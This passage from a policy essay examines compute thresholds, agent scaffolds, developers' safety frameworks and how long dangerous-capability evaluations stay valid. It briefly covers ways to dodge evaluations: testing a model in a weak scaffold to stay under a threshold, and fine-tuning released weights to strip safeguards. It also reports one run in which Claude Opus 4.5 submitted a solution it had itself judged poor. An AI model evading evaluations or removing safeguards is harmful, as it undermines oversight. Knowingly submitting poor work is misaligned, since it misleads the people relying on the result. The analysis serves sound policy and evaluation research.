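The smaller model in the new scaffold outscores the larger model in the old one, but the presumption covers only the larger model. If lawmakers had chosen the threshold because they considered a score of 44.5% dangerous, the new scaffold would bring every model trained with more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP up to that level. In general, a gain of G means a model trained with T/G FLOP can do what previously took T FLOP.

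The relevant gain is the improvement in scaffolds since lawmakers chose the compute threshold. If the better scaffold was already in use then and lawmakers accounted for it, the threshold doesn't need correcting for it. The gain also differs from task to task, so no single corrected threshold fits all tasks.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall below the California threshold, even under the law's cumulative count.

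A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, while the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If the guess is right, the California threshold would have missed the 12-point rise on SWE-bench Verified between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Both models ran in the same simple scaffold, so the rise came from better training rather than a better scaffold.

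Better training probably weakens a training-compute threshold faster than better scaffolds do. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was a sixfold gain from training each year, while the one large test of successive scaffold releases found no clear improvement.

But scaffold gains give regulators less opportunity to act. A better training method produces a new model, which regulators can examine before release if some rule brings it to their attention, whereas a better scaffold can make a model more capable after thousands of people have downloaded it.

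### Why regulators start with compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. For most language models, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The AI Act relies on developers making this kind of estimate in advance when it requires notification before training is complete. Nobody can test the finished model's capabilities at that stage.

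Training compute is also easy to measure and hard to hide. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion at present, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. A run of 10^26 operations occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 can sustain. A scaffold, by contrast, may be a few hundred lines of code that one person can write and share. Testing it takes some inference compute, but far less than training a leading model.

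A strong scaffold also needs a reasonably strong model. On the long medical tasks described earlier, a small Gemma model scored 1% in both scaffolds tested. As long as such limits hold, a compute threshold will exclude many models that no current scaffold could make dangerous. Despite the low figures for Claude, Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

How much errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If the law mostly requires companies to publish information, including a harmless model imposes a relatively small burden. The burden would be much greater under a law that required a licence for each release.

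Failing to cover a dangerous model is a more serious error. BackslashN worries that plans for international agreements depend on monitoring all computing clusters large enough to build dangerous AI. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than those plans assume. Scaffold progress adds to this problem because an agent built on a smaller model could be dangerous too.

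### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could respond by lowering the compute threshold as methods improve. The European Commission can already adjust the EU's threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep up with advances such as better algorithms.

Suppose a regulator wants a threshold of 10^26 operations to keep representing the same level of capability for two years. Training becomes six times as efficient each year, and scaffolds improve by 1.8 times a year, the illustrative rate from the worked forecast in the previous section:

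| Adjustment | Threshold after two years | H100 chips needed for a 100-day run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Better training | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| Better training and scaffolds | 8.6 × 10^23 | 250 |

A regulator would find it far harder to detect a run on 250 chips than one on 29,000, and many more organisations could afford it. Lowering the threshold to keep it at the same capability level therefore gives up much of what makes compute a convenient trigger. The right rate of reduction is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% interval for yearly gains in training efficiency runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which would put the threshold after two years between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^22, before any allowance for scaffolds.

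A lower threshold also covers developers whose models pose little risk. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has criticised a draft federal bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, that sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. He expects the bill to cover much smaller startups eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also argues that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

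The concern about costs is reasonable, because a fixed threshold will cover more companies as computing becomes cheaper. But the argument rests partly on the article's estimate that leading models use roughly 10^27 of training compute, about a hundred times 10^25. Kaplan's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26. A threshold well above 10^25 could therefore miss some of the models it is meant to cover.

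### Testing the whole agent

A rule based on capability would apply whenever an agent could do something dangerous, whether the ability came from training or from the scaffold. It would not apply to a large model that had no dangerous skills. The main difficulty is that test results depend on who builds the agent. A developer could stay below a capability threshold by testing its model in a weak scaffold, deliberately or not. In one of the coding experiments described earlier, a poor adapter lowered a model's score by more than 50 points. A capability rule therefore has to specify the inference budget and require testing with several good scaffolds, including any that the developer uses internally.

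Three bills in Congress would move federal law in this direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
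- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release works well for scaffolds that already exist, but it does not cover scaffolds that other people write later unless the regulator can reopen its decision. Reopening the decision on an open-weight model would not recall the copies already in circulation, so the evaluators should leave a safety margin for later scaffolds when they approve such a model.

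Unlike outside testers, evaluators inside a company can see unreleased scaffolds and how staff use the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes such evaluators as one of five principles for federal law, alongside mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally.

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only a new model triggers the wait, a developer could get a similar jump in capability without waiting by putting an existing model in a much better research scaffold. Applying the wait to any large increase in what the developer's research agents can do would close that gap.

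OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another way to pace AI development. As Kaplan describes it, companies would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects pretraining improvements that a compute threshold misses, but the other measurements would have to include tests of complete agents to cover reinforcement learning and scaffolds.

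### Rules for companies

A law can also apply to companies instead of individual models. SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue test. A rule based entirely on a company's size or research spending would cover its smaller models and its own scaffolds, so a developer could not avoid the rule by training more efficiently. But it would exclude independent scaffold builders and any small company with an unusually capable model.

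Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule based on how a company uses all its computing power. Companies would regularly disclose the shares they use for serving customers, research and other purposes, and independent auditors would check the figures. A cap would limit the share used for research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, by about a year.

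The cap would slow a developer's own scaffold research if the auditors counted scaffold experiments as capabilities research. It would do little to slow outsiders and might help them. In one example, the share of compute for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would have about 2.7 times as much inference compute, which they could use for longer agent runs. The cap may still be worthwhile because it slows the development of stronger models, but it would not hold the capability of existing models constant.

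### Inference limits and duties for users

Limiting inference compute per task would reduce the gains that AISI found from larger token budgets in cyber tests, but a better scaffold would still achieve more within the same limit. The limit would also be hard to enforce because the amounts of compute are so small. AISI's runs at the larger budget cost only about $10 on average. A limit low enough to stop a single attack would also stop much ordinary programming.

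Limits on total use make more sense because they would restrict someone trying to run thousands of attacks at once. The provider of a closed model could enforce them through customer accounts. Use of open-weight models is much harder to limit because people can run them on rented or private computers.

Duties on those who build and deploy agents address scaffolds most directly. Rules could require a company that sells a hacking agent to test it, restrict who can use it and keep records, whether or not the company trained the model. These duties should depend on what the agent does, because a rule covering every scaffold would apply to anyone who writes a short program that calls a model.

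Liability is another way to reach these companies. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided by fault. A court applying that principle could hold the scaffold's builder responsible for removing a safeguard and the model's developer responsible for failing to provide one. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to consider how others might use their models.

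Mowshowitz supports keeping liability but argues that it cannot ensure safety alone, because the incentives are wrong. A small company can cause far more damage than it could ever pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a criminal who runs a downloaded model in a private scaffold. The decision to release the weights is the last effective point of control over such users.

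## How long does a dangerous-capability evaluation stay valid?

How long a dangerous-capability evaluation stays valid depends on how far the tested agent was from the dangerous level and how fast scaffolds improve afterwards. If the model would have needed four times the training compute to become dangerous, published rates of improvement imply that the evaluation stays valid for between four and a half months and a year. But those rates are old and probably too high for scaffolds alone. Leading developers now reassess their models every few months or when a model changes, but they do not publish a numerical margin that would let outsiders judge whether this is often enough.

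### Calculating the validity period

The safety margin is the distance between the capability that evaluators measured and the level they judge dangerous. In terms of training compute, a margin of M means that a model trained with M times the compute would reach the dangerous level in the same scaffold. If scaffolds improve by r orders of magnitude a year, after t years they are worth a factor of 10^(r × t). The evaluation expires when that factor reaches M:

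validity in years = log10(M) / r

For a margin of 4, log10(M) is about 0.6. At one order of magnitude a year, the evaluation stays valid for 0.6 years, or about seven months.

| Safety margin | 0.6 orders of magnitude a year | 1 order of magnitude a year | 1.6 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the compute | 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |
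| 16 times | 24 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Squaring the margin, from 4 to 16, only doubles the time.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the three rates from techniques published up to October 2023. The rates illustrate the method but do not predict how long a current evaluation will stay valid, because they include gains from further training and rising inference budgets, and newer models already do some of what those techniques added. The earlier forecasting example used a made-up rate of 1.8 times a year for improvement from scaffolds alone. At that rate, a fourfold margin would last 28 months.

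The margin is hard to measure too. Anthropic's first safety policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in compute. In an October 2024 review of its compliance, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on rough predictions instead, which it considered acceptable while capabilities improved smoothly with scale.

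Evaluators can work in test scores instead of converting to compute. Suppose they judge a score of 50% dangerous, the agent scores 35%, and better scaffolds add 10 points a year to this model's score. The evaluation then stays valid for 18 months. Evaluators don't have to estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute would add, but they still have to measure how quickly better scaffolds raise scores on the dangerous task.

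Both versions also assume steady progress. A single new scaffold that improved performance as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would use up a fourfold margin on the day people adopted it. A retest schedule therefore also needs a rule that brings the next test forward when someone publishes a much better scaffold.

### What developers commit to now

The main policies that show how developers handle this are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and two from OpenAI. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's own approach to severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, including those of California's SB 53.

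| Developer | When it reassesses a model | Elicitation | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a risk report every three to six months, which covers all its public models | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no particular scaffold required | No number in its rules for risk reports |
| OpenAI | Before deployment, then a decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | The best scaffolds available, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that rarely refuses | "Appropriate" margins, with no number |
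| Google DeepMind | Before the first external deployment, then when a new version is materially more capable and this could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Scaffolds and inference compute that approximate the systems people will probably build | Alert thresholds that give early warning, with no number |

Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A better scaffold for an old model is not listed as a trigger. Evidence about such a scaffold could go unreported for up to six months, until the next risk report, and the rules for those reports do not explicitly require Anthropic to rerun its tests each time.

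OpenAI's six-monthly decision has three exceptions. The company will not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework is also OpenAI's public summary of how it follows that code. The first exception would apply even when outsiders had built much better scaffolds, if OpenAI takes "capabilities" to mean what the model can do in the scaffolds it tested before.

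Other parts of OpenAI's rules do cover scaffolds. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises an earlier update if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance because it has built the model into its own systems in a riskier way. It may also run lighter tests when it believes a model's risks have changed. Under the Preparedness Framework, a new agent that substantially advances the frontier needs its own assessment, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. For scaffolds built by outsiders, OpenAI commits only to monitoring elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. These details may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

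Google DeepMind comes closest to the reasoning behind the formula. Its alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and the company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. But its rule for when to run a new full assessment applies to new versions of a model. If the model stays the same and outsiders write a better scaffold, the company would have to notice the improvement through its general monitoring.

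At the three illustrative rates, six months of progress uses up a twofold, 3.2-fold or 6.3-fold margin. A fourfold margin would be enough for that interval at the two lower rates but not at the highest. Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for a real model, because the companies promise margins in their frameworks without saying how large they are.

A first result can also be too uncertain to mark the start of an evaluation's period of validity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it. The threshold's definition includes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so OpenAI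 was judging an agent as well as a set of weights.

### The numerical triggers that came before

Developers used to publish numerical triggers for repeating an evaluation. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers would start protective measures at a capability level below the one known to be dangerous, to allow for later improvements. Early company policies combined this idea with two kinds of retest trigger, one for growth in effective compute and one for elapsed time.

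In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic also began with a three-month interval, but extended it to six months in October 2024 after finishing one round of tests three days late and finding that the extra time had improved its elicitation. A shorter interval can therefore produce worse tests, which the formula does not account for.

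Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute had grown fourfold on risk-related tests, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation progress had accumulated since the last assessment. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it could not measure those improvements well. It informally estimated that they were equivalent to tripling compute each year, so six months of progress would equal about 1.7 times the compute. This made the calendar trigger much stricter than the fourfold threshold.

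The full assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". In effect, the margin had to cover the progress Anthropic expected, but not a sudden breakthrough.

Both companies have since dropped these numbers. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind committed instead to testing its most powerful models "regularly", and its current rule depends on material changes in capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies on the risk reports. The new rules are more flexible, and a risk report covers every public model at once, including old ones. The old numbers also implied more precision than the tests could deliver, as the sixfold buffer showed. But they were definite enough for outsiders to check, and a company could still publish a rough margin with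 its uncertainty.

### Do evaluators use good enough scaffolds?

The formula assumes that evaluators tested the model in the best scaffold available. If attackers already have a scaffold worth twice as much training compute as the evaluators' scaffold, a margin of four shrinks to two. At a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year, the result then lasts less than four months instead of seven. If the attackers' scaffold is worth four times as much, the result was invalid from the start.

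Critics of current evaluations think simple scaffolds often understate the risk. Companies that sell coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor put far more work into their scaffolds than most evaluators can, and the critics doubt that organisations such as METR can judge what those products add. They also think evaluators face a dilemma, because weak elicitation gives false reassurance while strong elicitation done in public shows everyone else how to make models more capable.

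Developers' own experience partly supports the critics. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, which generates several answers and picks the best, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating capabilities was low. Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may try much harder to draw out dangerous capabilities than it does in testing, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect outsiders to try harder than its own staff.

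METR's experience suggests the opposite. Claude Code and Codex did not clearly outperform METR's simpler scaffolds, and they had problems of their own. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan in Claude Code, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, the model used up most of its limited queries on an automated script that did not print the results.

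Defenders of simple scaffolds add that METR had already worked hard to improve its scaffolds on its own tasks, and that this improved performance less than waiting about six months for a better model. They also point out that model developers advertise their coding benchmark scores while the makers of commercial scaffolds mostly do not, which would be odd if the scaffolds raised those scores a lot.

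This is fairly good evidence that an evaluator with a competent scaffold will not greatly underestimate a model on software tasks. It is weaker evidence for cyberattacks and biology, where fewer people have tried to build good scaffolds. Comparing scaffold gains with the gain from the next model is also more useful for forecasting the best agents than for deciding whether an old evaluation still holds, because even a smaller scaffold gain can push the old model past a dangerous level.

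The amount of elicitation needed depends on how far the model is below the threshold. A simple scaffold may be enough for a model that fails even the easiest steps of an attack. If a model seems to be just below the threshold, a gain of a few points could change the decision, so evaluators should try several strong scaffolds and larger budgets before concluding that it is below.

### Released weights

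A provider can restrict or withdraw a closed model that fails a retest, but nobody can recall released weights. The evaluation before release therefore has to stay valid for as long as someone might use the model to cause serious harm. Turning the formula around gives the margin needed for a period of T years:

M = 10^(r × T)

| Period to cover | 0.6 orders of magnitude a year | 1 order of magnitude a year | 1.6 orders of magnitude a year |
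|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times the compute | 10 times | 40 times |
| 3 years | 63 times | 1,000 times | 63,000 times |
| 5 years | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | 100 million times |

The largest margins are unrealistic because gains on a fixed model eventually run out. For long periods, a developer would do better to estimate the highest capability the model could reach with any scaffold and further training, and to release the weights only if that estimate is below the dangerous level.

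The illustrative rates suit released weights better than closed models in one respect, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes cost less than 0.01% as much as the original training. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Google DeepMind warns that users may also be able to remove the safeguards a developer trained into the model.

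An evaluation before release should therefore include fine-tuned versions without safeguards. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what its tests should cover if it plans to release a model's weights. It also says that releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, even though the model stays the same.

An evaluation may need to cover only a short period if stronger open-weight models soon appear, because attackers would probably switch to them. Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, each release could help justify the next while the total risk kept rising.

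Retesting an open-weight model is still worthwhile after release, even though the developer cannot recall the weights. If a retest finds a dangerous capability, evaluators can warn the people who would have to defend against an attack, and the developer can use the result to judge how large a margin its next release needs.

### Rerunning old models in new scaffolds

The best way to replace the illustrative rates with measured ones is to rerun old models in the best scaffolds from successive years, keeping the weights, tasks and inference budget fixed. To express the gain as an equivalent increase in training compute, researchers would also need scores from similar models trained with different amounts of compute.

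Suppose an old model scores 30% with the best scaffold from its release year and 45% with the best scaffold from a year later, and that ten times the training compute would also add 15 points. The year of scaffold progress then raised the score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, and at that rate a fourfold compute margin would have lasted about seven months.

With 200 independent tasks and one run of each, though, the 15-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the validity period could be from about 4 to 19 months. If the scaffolds were two years apart and the gain was 30 points, the range would narrow to 5.5 to 10.5 months. Old models help because they allow longer gaps between scaffolds. Repeated runs would reduce the error further, but uncertainty about what extra compute adds would remain.

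Researchers should include some tasks that the old model failed, because a dangerous capability may appear only with a better scaffold. They should also keep the tasks private, or at least block access to published solutions. Otherwise a new scaffold with web search could look better only because someone had posted the answers since the first test.

Some old closed models may no longer be available in their original form. In a document on a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores it first published. Open-weight models don't have this problem, and how long an evaluation stays valid matters most for them.

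The experiment with 35 releases of Qwen Code comes close to this design. It found no clear improvement, which would suggest that evaluations stay valid for a long time if the result held generally. But it covered only one product and ordinary software problems. METR's comparison cannot give a rate of improvement because its scaffolds date from about the same time. A rerun on cyberattack tasks, with the best scaffold from each year, would be much more informative.

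### What an evaluation report should record

Later researchers can repeat an evaluation only if the original report gives them enough detail:

- the exact version of the model, its settings, and any safeguards the evaluators removed
- the scaffold's code and version, including its prompts, tools and any changes made for the test
- the limits on tokens, money and time, and how much each run actually used
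- the result of every run on every task, and the rules for scoring it
- the score that would count as dangerous, and the estimated margin below it

Someone who repeats METR's comparison without knowing how it was run and scored could mistake small differences in method for scaffold progress. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. It changed Claude Code and Codex to tell the model how many tokens remained and to retry requests that timed out. It also had to rescore some runs because the scoring code had rejected correct answers with extra spaces or line breaks.

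A score at one budget is less useful than scores at several. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed how performance changed across levels of reasoning effort. Reporting the number of tokens used and the cost at each level would help later researchers match the budget.

Publishing the full record of an evaluation could help attackers, especially if the scaffold is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Evaluators could instead give that record to a government institute or another trusted body, and publish only the scores, budgets and version numbers. Anthropic already plans, in some cases, to share its risk reports almost unredacted with outside reviewers. If it also gave them the scaffolds and test records, they could rerun the evaluation a year later and measure how much of the margin was left.
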